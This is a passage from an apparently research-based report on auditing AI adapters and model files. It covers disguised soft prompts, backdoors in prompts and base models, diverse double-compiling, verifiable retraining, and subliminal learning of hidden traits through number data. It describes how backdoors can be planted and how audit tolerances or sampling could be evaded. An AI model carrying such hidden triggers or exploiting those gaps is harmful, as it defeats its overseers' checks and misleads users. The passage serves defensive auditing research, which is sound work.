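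A user can avoid the problem by running the model with the publisher's template instead of the one in the file. This doesn't help if the uploader has also altered the weights. All five malicious repositories advertised "uncensored" models, which have usually been modified to refuse less, so their weights wouldn't match the publisher's.

### How training produces a soft prompt

A soft prompt does the job of a written instruction, but it has no text for an auditor to compare with other text. A language model uses a table to replace each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers (1,280 of them in GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model). The vectors of a soft prompt have the same length but need not appear in the table.

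Training adjusts only these vectors and leaves the model unchanged. For each example, the model receives the soft prompt followed by the input, and training changes the vectors to make the correct answer more probable. A prompt of 14 vectors for GPT-2 Large has 14 × 1,280 = 17,920 numbers, far fewer than a typical LoRA adapter.

It seems natural to read a soft prompt by finding the word whose vector is nearest to each of the prompt's vectors. One common method takes the dot product of each prompt vector with every word's vector and picks the word with the highest result. This looks plausible because the same method should usually recover the original words from the vectors of an ordinary written prompt.

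But many different vectors have the same nearest word. Suppose vectors had only two numbers, and the only words in the vocabulary were "good" = (1, 0) and "bad" = (0, 1).

| Vector in the soft prompt | Score for "good" | Score for "bad" | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | good |
| (0.6, 0.5) | 0.6 | 0.5 | good |
| (3, −2) | 3 | −2 | good |

Only the first vector is really the word "good". The model would process the other two differently, but all three have the same reading.

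### Soft prompts that read as something else

In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) tested how misleading these readings can be. They trained soft prompts for five classification tasks, aiming for each prompt to perform its task well while its nearest words spelled out an unrelated text. The 62 texts they used were 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random passages, including a line of computer code. The table compares these prompts with ordinary soft prompts of the same length. The overlap score measures how closely the reading matched the chosen text, with 100 being a perfect match.

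| Task | Accuracy, ordinary soft prompt | Accuracy, misleading soft prompt | Overlap with the chosen text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two ratings | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1 |
| Film reviews, five ratings | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2 |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4 |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9 |
| Type of question | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1 |

One prompt sorted news stories with 89.2% accuracy, but it read, word for word, as an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. The text can even contradict the task, as in Khashabi and colleagues' example of a prompt that classifies a review's sentiment but reads as an instruction to reverse that sentiment.

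They also trained prompts whose nearest words correctly described the task. These lost about 1.6% of their accuracy compared with ordinary soft prompts, and the misleading ones lost about 1.5%. An accurate description was no easier to produce than a false one, so if a prompt's nearest words match its maker's claims, that is hardly any evidence that the claims are true.

Very short prompts were harder to disguise, with an overlap below 60 for prompts of four tokens. Disguising prompts was easier with larger models, and on one task the accuracy loss fell from 1.2% on the smallest version of GPT-2 to 0.2% on the largest. Even the largest had only 1.5 billion weights, so the experiments don't show how far the trend continues. But the disguise works because many vectors share a nearest word and the later layers can magnify the differences between them, which applies to any model that turns words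 into vectors in this way.

Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applicants. The prompt discriminates against a minority, but the words nearest to its vectors describe a fair ranking, and the company shows these words to customers as reassurance. A customer could test that description by entering the same words as an ordinary prompt and comparing the rankings. Different rankings would show that the words don't explain what the soft prompt does, but even if the rankings matched, the soft prompt might still respond to a trigger that was absent from the test.

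### Backdoors in soft prompts

*BadPrompt* (2022) showed that an attacker needs only a few poisoned examples to put a backdoor in a soft prompt, even if the base model is clean. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) extends this kind of attack to models that find objects in images.

There has been less work on detection. PEFTGuard can't examine a soft prompt because it needs the matrices A and B, which a soft prompt doesn't have. Lelle's probe battery would work in principle, since it needs only the model's answers, but it would have the same difficulty with triggers that resemble none of its phrases. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) lists LMSanitator as a defence for prompt tuning, but LMSanitator deals with backdoors that come from the base model.

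*BAPLe++* (2026) proposes replacing a suspect prompt without first deciding whether it has a backdoor. It concerns medical models that match images to text, where the trigger is a change to the image. The user trains a new prompt on a small set of trusted examples and keeps the suspect one as a guide to what to avoid. For each of the c possible diagnoses, the model turns the prompt and the diagnosis into a vector of length 1. The defence compares the vectors from the two prompts:

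D = (sum of the squared distances between the two vectors for each diagnosis) / c

Training rewards the new prompt for classifying the trusted examples correctly and for having a large D. Because the attacker adjusted the suspect prompt and the trigger together to make images with the trigger match the wrong diagnosis, moving away from that pairing should make the trigger less effective. D can't exceed 4, because two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so the reward for distance is limited.

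The user needs labelled examples for this, and someone who has enough of them may not need a stranger's prompt. If the suspect prompt was harmless, avoiding it might mean missing a good solution. A clean prompt is also not enough if the base model has a backdoor. *BadBone* (2026) studied image models with such backdoors, and most of these models got past existing defences.

### Whether a readable prompt is safe

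A prompt made entirely of ordinary words avoids the false readings, but the base model still determines what those words do. Fogel and colleagues gave three models the same kind of hidden instruction in a benchmark of agent tasks. GPT-OSS-20B carried it out 69% of the time, Mistral-8B 61% and Qwen3-8B 19%. In most of the cases where Qwen3-8B didn't carry it out, its reasoning either covered only the user's task or ran out of space, so the low rate wasn't a sign of greater caution. A different version of the model might well obey more often, so an auditor who finds that an instruction has little effect on one model can't assume it will have little effect on another.

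A prompt can do harm without containing any suspicious instruction. *ChatBug*, an earlier study cited by Fogel and colleagues, found that using a different format from the one in a model's training can weaken its safety training and make it comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. A reader looking for malicious sentences in a template would miss this, because the only change might be to the markers between messages. An innocent-looking phrase could also trigger a backdoor in the base model. A template that added the Latin phrase from Gaperon-8B to every conversation would make that model switch to French, but the phrase would look like a harmless quotation to anyone who didn't know about the backdoor.

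Reading a template is only part of an audit, but it makes the rest much easier because the auditor can see which conditions change the prompt. Three yes-or-no conditions, for example, can combine in at most eight ways, so the auditor can write messages that produce each combination and run them on the base model that the company will use. With a soft prompt, the auditor can't see any such conditions and has to guess which messages might matter.

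## Wheeler's double compilation and retraining an adapter from its recipe

An auditor can repeat the process a file's maker claims to have used and compare the results, instead of searching the finished file for signs of a backdoor. The known defence against Thompson's attack works this way. The programmer Henry Spencer outlined it in a few sentences in 1998, and Wheeler developed it into a complete method called diverse double-compiling (DDC).

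### Compiling the compiler twice

Suppose an auditor has a suspect compiler binary and the source code it supposedly came from. Compiling the source with the suspect binary could simply reproduce the backdoor. Another maker's compiler would avoid that, but its output would look different even if the suspect binary were honest. DDC solves this by compiling once more:

1. A second compiler, from a different maker, compiles the suspect compiler's source code.
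2. The compiler that comes out of step 1 compiles the same source code again.
3. The auditor compares the output of step 2 with the suspect binary, bit for bit.

The compiler from step 1 will differ from the suspect binary because a different compiler translated it. But if the suspect binary is a faithful translation of its source, the two should behave the same, since both come from that source. Two compilers may turn a program that adds 2 and 2 into different instructions, but both versions will print 4. A compiler's output is another binary, so the step 1 compiler and a faithful suspect compiler should produce identical files from the same source code.

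With the 1975 compiler, step 2 would have produced the clean file and so exposed the backdoor. The second compiler can be slow, lack most features and produce code for another kind of processor, as long as it translates this one program correctly.

If the maker built the suspect compiler with a different compiler, such as an older version, the auditor uses the source of that parent compiler in step 1. Wheeler also recommends first repeating the original build with the original tools to check that it gives the same binary. He found that it often doesn't, because many organisations don't record enough information to repeat their own builds.

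### What the proof assumes

DDC depends on three main assumptions. The second compiler must translate the source code correctly, including any non-standard language features it uses. The compiler under test must be deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output. The second compiler, the computer and the comparison program must not contain a backdoor that affects the test.

That last assumption is easier to satisfy than it sounds. The second compiler could contain many backdoors aimed at other programs and still work for DDC. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways. The auditor chooses the second compiler after the attack, and can write one specially or keep the choice secret.

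Wheeler proved DDC correct in formal logic, using a theorem prover to find the proofs and another program to check them. One proof shows that if the files match, the suspect binary corresponds to its source. Another shows that an honestly built compiler will always match. Only the second proof requires the compiler to be deterministic. If it isn't, an honestly built compiler might fail the test, but a match would still show that the binary corresponds to its source. An attacker can therefore defeat DDC only by making one of its assumptions false.

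Wheeler tried DDC on four compilers: a small C compiler, a small Lisp compiler, a deliberately corrupted version of the Lisp compiler, and the widely used GCC. DDC exposed the corrupted one. GCC took much more work, because Wheeler and a colleague tried many set-ups that they expected to match but that differed for innocent reasons. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't prove an attack.

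*David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* explains that a match only entitles the auditor to read the compiler's source code instead of its binary. The source may still do something its users wouldn't want, and DDC wouldn't normally detect that. In 2016, for example, programmers discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly inserting usage-reporting calls into the programs it compiled.

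### Reproducible builds and bootstrapping

DDC needs a reproducible build, meaning one that gives the same result every time, and many software projects now have one. Anyone can then compile the published source and check that the result is identical to the published binary. Users can do this with the whole of Tails, an operating system designed for privacy. The check exposes a backdoor inserted on the maker's build machine, but not one in a compiler that everybody uses.

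Bootstrapping reduces the dependence on that shared compiler by building everything from a small or old starting point. The compiler for Google's Go language has been written in Go since version 1.5, but version 1.4 was written in C. Anyone can start with a C compiler, build version 1.4, and use each version to build a later one up to the current release. Go's builds have been fully reproducible since version 1.21, so people who start from different C compilers can compare the resulting Go compilers.

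GNU Mes, a small compiler for bootstrapping a complete operating system, has been checked with DDC. Its developers compiled it on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC and got identical files each time. Wheeler welcomes this but points out that the three systems have a lot in common, including GCC, so one attack might have affected all of them.

### The recipe for an adapter

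Instead of source code, an adapter has a recipe, which consists of the base model, the training data, the training code and its settings, the random seed, and the hardware and software that ran the training. Training turns the recipe into weights much as a compiler turns source code into a binary. If an auditor retrains the adapter from its recipe and gets an identical file, the recipe accounts for every number in the file.

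Retraining an adapter from its recipe and comparing the result with the supplied weights would avoid most of the detectors' difficulties. A backdoor edited into the weights after training would cause a mismatch even if no statistical test could recognise it.

The recipe has to be exact. It should identify the base model by its hash, because Aharon and colleagues found that the names on adapters' pages are unreliable. The random numbers matter too, because retraining from the tampered ones behind the random-features backdoor would reproduce that backdoor exactly.

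*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a remedy in which the maker has to compute the seed from a hash of the entire dataset and a 32-bit number of their choice. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples, so changing a single bit of the data changes both. The maker can still choose among about 4.3 billion seeds, but has to train with a seed to find out what it does.

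Adapters are easier to audit this way than base models because they cost much less to retrain. Goel and colleagues' very small adapters cost about 1.6 cents each to train. At that price an auditor could retrain 100,000 of them for $1,600, although most public adapters are larger and would cost more. Training Open-1B, a base model with only 1.6 billion weights, took about four weeks on 48 high-end processors (GPUs), according to *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026).

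### Why retraining gives different weights

Rounding is the obstacle to an exact match. As with compiled networks, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel units and then combines the parts. The split depends on the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the software.

Donaghy and colleagues describe several other causes. Some processors round once when they compute a × b + c, while others round twice. Some treat extremely small numbers as zero. Different manufacturers' random number generators produce different numbers from the same seed. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so small differences accumulate.

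Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU. They used the same seed and software versions and turned on all the settings meant to make training repeatable. The weights still differed between GPU types, but repeated runs on one type were identical. This suggests that if the maker of a small adapter trained it on a single GPU with those settings, an auditor can rent a GPU of the same type, install the same software and expect an exact match.

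If that isn't possible, the auditor can accept a close match. The usual measure, which Choi and colleagues apply to one stretch of training at a time, is

error = (distance between the maker's and the auditor's final weights) / (average distance that the two runs moved the weights)

Suppose both runs moved the weights by a distance of 10 and ended 0.3 apart. The error is 3%, so an auditor who allows 5% would accept the adapter. But a maker who knows the limit could train honestly and then move the weights by almost 0.5 in any direction. Rounding errors push the weights in roughly arbitrary directions, whereas an attacker would choose the direction with the most effect. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can't detect backdoors that need only small changes to the weights. DDC avoids this problem because it requires an exact match.

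### Exact matches on different hardware

Srivastava and colleagues deal with differences between GPUs by having the maker record some of the rounding. The maker and the auditor both calculate at higher precision than they need and round the result after each operation, which removes most of the differences. The results can then differ only when a value falls near a rounding boundary. If one GPU gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The maker logs which way it rounded each such value, and the auditor rounds it the same way.

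With this method, all three types of GPU produced identical weights, including when Srivastava and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per training step. The log does let a dishonest maker choose the rounding that suits them. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to plant a backdoor the maker has chosen, because the maker must still use the agreed data and settings. That is plausible, but they leave a full analysis for later work.

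They also describe how to settle a dispute if the weights don't match. Both sides save a hash of the weights at regular intervals and compare the one halfway through the run. If the hashes match, the runs diverged in the second half, and otherwise in the first. Both sides then repeat the comparison at the middle of that half, and so on. With 1,000 saved hashes, about ten comparisons locate the interval where the runs first differ, and a judge has to repeat only that part of the training.

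Another solution is to fix the order of every calculation. Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn did this for all of Open-1B's training and published the data, the code and a hash for each step. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU or an Apple computer and should get the same bits. They write that the final hash "definitively proves that the model was trained exactly as declared", but this is true only once people have replayed every step. The run had roughly 85,000 steps. If volunteers checked 1% of them, a single altered step would have a 99% chance of going undetected.

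Their calculations also depend on a library that the paper describes as proprietary. An auditor who replays a step with Gensyn's library is trusting code from the organisation under audit, which DDC's second compiler is meant to avoid. An independent library that performs the same operations in the same order would solve this problem.

*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes the order of addition irrelevant when training uses a 4-bit number format. The products of such numbers have so few digits that a GPU can usually add them without rounding. The total is then the same in any order, as it is when a calculator with enough digits adds prices in whole cents. In one test, 99.2% of matrix multiplication results needed no rounding. The software checks which results are exact and recalculates the others exactly.

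Rhyner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight Qwen model for 200 steps on AMD GPUs and again on NVIDIA GPUs, and got identical weights. This is the closest thing so far to diverse double-compiling (DDC) for neural networks. A backdoor in one manufacturer's chips or compiler would have made the weights differ, unless the other manufacturer's had the same backdoor. However, both runs used the CertiSum code, so someone still has to check that code.

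### Checking without the data or a full rerun

A maker may be unwilling to publish the data, or a company may have paid someone else for a fine-tuning run too large to repeat. Several protocols try to verify training in such cases.

In Choi and colleagues' protocol, the maker gives a trusted auditor the training data, the code and copies of the weights saved at various points in training. A model does unusually well on text it has just been trained on, and this advantage fades as training continues, so each saved copy should do best on the data that the maker says came immediately before it. Checking for this pattern exposes invented copies and skipped data, but not secret extra data, because the auditor can't test the model on examples the maker never disclosed. Retraining a stretch of the run can expose the extra data if the auditor picks the right stretch. Choi and colleagues say the protocol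 can't yet detect inserted backdoors.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, report better results at detecting secretly added data. Their software keeps a signed record of every update to the weights and replays a random 1% of the updates. It almost always detected data that had been added, removed or substituted in the amounts that earlier research had found necessary to poison large training runs effectively.

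An adapter can be backdoored with much less poisoned data; Lelle's backdoor took only 25 examples. If a maker slips one undeclared example into each of 25 updates, an auditor who replays a random 1% of the updates will miss all 25 with probability 0.99²⁵, or about 78%. For something as small as an adapter, the auditor should replay every update. Liu and Sharma's faster version also relies on a disguised program that runs on the maker's own computer and signs the records. They assume that the maker can't take the program apart or imitate it.

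*ReplayAudit* (2026) also uses selective replay for outsourced fine-tuning. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a related system that gives LoRA the same guarantees as full fine-tuning with less overhead, because LoRA has far fewer numbers to hash.

Zero-knowledge proofs let a maker prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the data that went into it, and they require no trusted auditor or rerun. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls parameter-efficient fine-tuning the natural starting point for proofs of training, because the large base model doesn't change. In *zkLoRA* (2025), Liao, Wang and colleagues built the first such system for LoRA. Anyone can verify its proof of an update in under four seconds, but producing the proof for a single update on a single example takes about 278 seconds for a model with 3 billion weights. At that rate, one pass through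 the 546 texts that Lelle used would take 42 hours.

The table compares the reported costs.

| Method | Tested on | How it checks training | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | GPT-2, 124 million weights | Memory tests, some approximate retraining | 1.3% of the training compute, plus any retraining |
| Srivastava and colleagues | GPT-2, 117 million weights | Exact retraining | 1.2–1.4 times the usual time for the maker, 1.3–1.7 for the auditor |
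| Donaghy and colleagues | Open-1B, 1.6 billion weights | Exact replay of any step | 5.2–6.8 times the usual time |
| Rhyner and colleagues | Three models, 8–14 billion weights | Exact retraining | 1.1–1.6 times the usual time with larger inputs |
| Liu and Sharma | Models of up to 2 billion weights | Signed records, 1% of updates replayed | Up to 1.19 times the usual time |
| Liao and colleagues | LoRA on six models, 3–13 billion weights | Zero-knowledge proof | 278–803 seconds per update on one example |

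Only Liao and colleagues' figures are for LoRA. The others come from training all of a model's weights, and figures for adapters could be quite different.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids the computation needed to prove every training step by instead proving that the finished weights reach a claimed score on a set of test texts. This prevents a maker from lying about performance, but a backdoored adapter can really reach the claimed score, so a valid proof doesn't rule out a backdoor.

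Even a perfect match or a proof of every step has the same limit as DDC. It only lets the auditor rely on reading the training data instead of the weights. Reading the data would have been enough to catch Lelle's adapter, whose poisoned examples all began with the same phrase. It may not always be enough, since harmless-looking data can pass on a hidden trait. If a zero-knowledge proof keeps the data secret, users learn only that the maker trained the adapter correctly on some fixed set of data, which may be poisoned.

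### What a signature on a model file establishes

Most makers publish neither their data nor a proof, so many users can check only where a file came from. A maker can sign the file's hash, and a valid signature shows that the file hasn't changed since the holder of the private key signed it. This protects users against a hub or re-uploader who swaps the file, and makes it harder for the maker to deny having published the original.

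A signature doesn't show that the file is safe. Wheeler quotes a warning from the developers of Qubes, an operating system designed for security, that correctly signed code can still have a backdoor if its developer is malicious, has been blackmailed or has a compromised laptop. Mir2k could have signed both the harmless chat templates and the malicious ones that replaced them, and every signature would have been valid. Similarly, a maker's signature on a statement about the training data proves who made the statement, not whether it is true.

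Honest makers can also sign a file without knowing what is in it. In 2015 attackers persuaded app developers to use a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's programming software, which added malicious code to the apps it compiled. The security company FireEye counted more than 4,000 affected apps, including WeChat. Those apps came from the developers named on them. An adapter's maker who used tampered training software would likewise be signing a file without knowing what was in it.

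Signatures connect a file to a person or company with a reputation to lose, which makes it easier to follow Thompson's suggestion and trust the people who wrote it. A signature is useful evidence if it belongs to a laboratory with years of good work behind it, but tells us little if it belongs to an account opened last week, as many accounts on a public hub may be. A signature also wouldn't have helped PWB, because Thompson could have signed his compiler.

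Wheeler accepts that everyone has to trust other people for most things, and sees the lack of any independent way to check as the real problem. Retraining provides a way to check. If a hub or a university retrained an adapter, got the same file and signed the result, its signature would confirm that it had done this check, and users wouldn't have to rely on the maker's reputation. For many small adapters, this would cost a few cents or dollars each. It doesn't happen today mainly because makers keep their data private.

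## Harmless-looking training data that passes on a hidden trait

People increasingly fine-tune models on text that other models wrote, and this text can pass on a trait that no reader would find in it. An auditor could therefore reproduce an adapter exactly by retraining it, read all its training data, and still not know what the adapter does.

### Numbers from a model that loves owls

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, demonstrated this with lists of numbers. Their experiment had four steps:

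1. They gave a model a trait, such as a love of owls, through an instruction or fine-tuning. This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher continued lists of random numbers.
3. A filter discarded every reply that wasn't a list of numbers in a strict format.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model on the remaining lists. This copy is the student.

The student then chose owls much more often when asked for its favourite animal. A control student, trained on numbers that the base model wrote without the instruction, did not, so the change didn't come from number training in general. Code and worked solutions to mathematics problems also passed on traits. One teacher gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, and so did its student, although Cloud and colleagues had trained the student only on solutions that were correct and looked harmless.

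In their independent reproduction, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained rank-8 LoRA adapters for Qwen 2.5 7B on 10,000 number lists per trait. A student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But students whose teachers favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did, and Ministral 8B acquired almost nothing from its own teachers.

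Reading the data doesn't help much in detecting the trait. Cloud and colleagues checked many examples by hand and with language models, and neither method reliably found it. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's lists from the control's, and its AUC was 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

### Why the student needs the same base

The effect mostly disappears when teacher and student have different base models. Training on numbers generated by a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed a student based on the same model but not one based on Qwen 2.5. However, traits passed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version. Models with different names can therefore still be similar enough for a trait to pass between them.

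Cloud and colleagues also prove that if teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step towards the teacher's output, on any input, moves the student towards the teacher overall, or at least not away from it.

A model with only two weights, a and b, shows why. Its score for owls is a, and its score for some number is a + b. The teacher's owl training raises a from 0 to 1. The student trains only to match the teacher's number score. Both weights affect that score equally, so training raises both by the same amount, which also raises the student's owl score.

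| | a | b | Number score, a + b | Owl score, a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared base | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Student | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The student has picked up half of the owl preference without any training on owls. An unrelated model might calculate its number score from weights that don't affect its owl score, so it could match the teacher's numbers perfectly without picking up any of the preference.

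The theorem doesn't establish how far the student moves, and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that it covers only one training step, whereas real training takes many. The theorem explains how transfer can happen but doesn't guarantee that it will.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed explanation for language models. An instruction to love cats has roughly the same effect as adding one fixed vector to the teacher's internal activations. This vector makes the teacher talk about cats, but it also has arbitrary side effects on which numbers the teacher picks. Filtering removes the talk of cats but leaves the side effects. A student with the same internal structure can reproduce them by learning a similar vector, which also makes it love cats. When Blank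 and colleagues undid the student's shift along that vector, more than half of the acquired behaviour disappeared. In a different model the same vector would have different side effects, so training on the numbers doesn't produce a love of cats.

### Adapters are especially susceptible

A small adapter picks up more of a teacher's hidden trait than a fully fine-tuned model does. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. The fully fine-tuned student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, and a rank-1 adapter did so 87% of the time. A plausible reason is that an adapter with so few parameters can't learn the details of thousands of lists, so training settles on a simple change that fits them all, such as adopting the teacher's preference.

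Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reported that the effect was strongest at middle ranks and vanished with full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found that the effect weakens steadily as the rank rises. They also found that full fine-tuning can pass on the trait when given far more data, so calling the effect a LoRA artifact is too dismissive.

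Nief and colleagues' other main finding, which matters more to an auditor, is that the acquired trait often shows only under the system prompt (the standing instruction placed before a conversation) that the student had in training. One set of students was trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, under a prompt that called the model ChatGPT. At rank 8, they mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under that prompt, 13.0% with an empty prompt and 0.9% with Qwen's usual one. Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is fragile, but this fragility is a problem for an auditor because the system prompt behaves like a trigger. The published data at least shows which prompt to test with.

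### A backdoor carried by numbers

According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues acknowledged that favourite animals and trees are simple traits and that more complex ones needed further study. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) have since tested whether a backdoor can be passed on in the same way. Their teacher models replied in French if the prompt gave a woman's name and in English otherwise. They trained student models on about 90,000 of a teacher's number lists, which contained no names and no French. The students then answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none of the others. The teachers answered in French on 95.5% of prompts with women's names.

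These students had more to learn from than an auditor would normally see, because they trained on the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token. Students trained on only the numbers needed 4.5 million lists to reach a rate of 17.0%, which fell to 8.5% by the end of training. Lelle's training set had 546 texts, so the data behind a typical small adapter is probably too small to pass on a backdoor of this kind. Other traits need much less data. Students improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters after training on 11,000 ordinary answers from a teacher that was good at it, even though none of the answers involved counting letters.

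### Searching the data by its effect

If the content of the data reveals nothing, an auditor might estimate what each example does to the model. Data attribution methods calculate whether a training step on an example would make a given behaviour more likely. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested three such methods on number lists. On one Qwen model, training on only the 10% of tokens that the best method ranked highest produced as strong a preference for dogs as training on everything. The ranking was much less useful for elephants. When whole lists were ranked instead of single tokens, none of the methods worked on the model Olmo 3 7B, except for the dog preference.

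A more reliable approach is to look for divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers, but the auditor needs those other teachers to find them. Attribution requires the auditor to name the behaviour first, and an auditor who can name it can test the adapter for it directly.

Some hidden influence is easier to detect by reading the data. Feng and colleagues describe phantom transfer, in which a teacher model that is fond of, say, the United Kingdom answers ordinary questions, and a filter removes every answer that seems to refer to the country. The remaining answers can affect unrelated base models too. Later work found that these answers still contain faint traces of the preference, which people and language models can often spot. That fits the explanation above, since a signal that works on any model has to be in the meaning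 of the text.

Auditors also have to test the full training mixture, because testing suspicious examples separately can understate their effect. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating at programming tasks, all with the same system prompt. Under that prompt, the model gave harmful answers about 7% of the time, roughly as often as before fine-tuning. When they added clean examples without the prompt, reducing the poisoned share to 20%, the rate rose to 16%. Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone leave unclear whether the bad behaviour belongs to the task or to the prompt. The clean examples show the task without the bad behaviour, so the model links that behaviour to the prompt.

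The auditor also needs to know which parts of the data counted in training. In preliminary experiments, Long and Paulo (2026, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*) changed a model's favourite animal just by choosing which numbers training ignored. The numbers were harmless, since they came from an ordinary random number generator rather than a teacher model, and the choice of which to ignore was in the training settings.

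### Passing a trait down the generations

Later versions of Thompson's compiler got the character code for \v from earlier binaries rather than from their source. A trait can pass down a line of language models in a similar way. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) started with teachers that had a preference for owls and trained ten generations of students. Each student was a fresh copy of the same base model with a new adapter, trained only on numbers written by the previous generation. The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The first generation of students did so in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth in 21.1%. The base model mentioned owls in none of its 300 answers.

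These averages come from three chains, and Vo and colleagues chose two of the starting teachers because most of their output would pass the filter. In another chain, the teacher wrote mostly words, so the filter removed nearly everything, and the trait died out.

Without the system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its internal activations still differed from the base model's in the same direction as the teachers' did. When Vo and colleagues added that difference to the base model, it mentioned owls in 19% of answers, even without the system prompt. An auditor who tested these students only on their behaviour under an empty prompt would have passed all of them.

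Thompson's backdoor copied itself exactly, whereas the love of owls weakened as it was passed on. His code looked for particular phrases and copied itself by design, but a list of numbers does neither. The trait spreads as a side effect of imitation, so rewording a phrase couldn't stop it, but it also isn't guaranteed to reach the next generation.

A more important difference is that Thompson's final source code was clean, so an untampered compiler would have turned it into a clean program. The owl teacher's numbers only look clean, and training on them without any tampering still produces the trait if the base model is the right one. An auditor who repeats that training will get a perfect match, and a proof that the maker followed the recipe will be valid, because the maker did follow it.

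### Checking where the data came from

An auditor therefore has to check who or what wrote the data, as well as what it contains. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found that both the model that generated a dataset and the prompts given to that model affected which traits a student model acquired. The recipe should identify the generating model by its hash, name its base model and include its full system prompt. Auditors should be most suspicious of data from a model that has the same base model as the adapter.

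A maker can also lie about how the training data was generated. If the generating model is public, the auditor can run it again with the recorded prompts, settings and random seed, and check that it writes the same text. If the data is lists of numbers, for example, a secret instruction to love owls would change some of them. The check works best on the hardware and software the maker used, because rounding can differ on others.

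Auditors could also train an unrelated base model on the same data, which resembles Wheeler's use of a second compiler. If an adapter shows a behaviour on its intended base but the same data doesn't produce it on the unrelated one, the data may contain a hidden signal. This test is an inference from the experiments, and nobody appears to have tried it as an audit. Dubiński and colleagues came close when they trained a Nemotron model on answers from their Qwen-based letter-counting teacher. The Nemotron model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control, although direct training on the task raised its score to 80.9%.

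Wheeler's method ends with two files that should be identical. Adapters for different base models can't be identical, so the auditor has to compare the models' behaviour, which will differ in many innocent ways. As a control, the auditor could have a trusted model answer the same prompts, train an adapter on those answers for each base, and look for a change that only the suspect data causes and only on the intended base. The auditor would still have to ask a question that reveals the trait and, for a backdoor, include its trigger. The test would also miss influences that work on every model, such as phantom transfer, for which reading the data is the better check.

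An auditor with access to the generating model may not need to guess the trait. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, have one teacher write datasets for several unrelated tasks and train an adapter on each. The tasks change the weights in different ways, but the teacher's trait should change them in much the same way every time. For each direction in which the weights might move, the method in effect divides the average movement by its variance across the adapters:

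| Direction | Movement in three adapters | Mean | Variance | Mean / variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A skill that some tasks need more than others | 2, 5, 8 | 5 | 6 | 0.83 |
| The trait | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 1 | 0.0067 | 150 |

The trait can be detected even though it is the smaller change. In tests with ten tasks, Egan and colleagues estimated the direction from nine adapters and removed it from the tenth, which suppressed the animal preference without harming the adapter's task. Amplifying the direction instead made the model mention the animal in reply to unrelated questions, so an auditor could discover the trait without already suspecting it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports identifying such traits from a single student's LoRA weights, without the training data.

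Egan and colleagues' method always returns a direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so the auditor has to work out what the direction means. They tested the method only on animal preferences in one Qwen model and left backdoors for later work. A backdoor may be harder to find this way, because the method relies on the trait affecting every dataset about equally.

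## Defences that work without a verdict on the adapter

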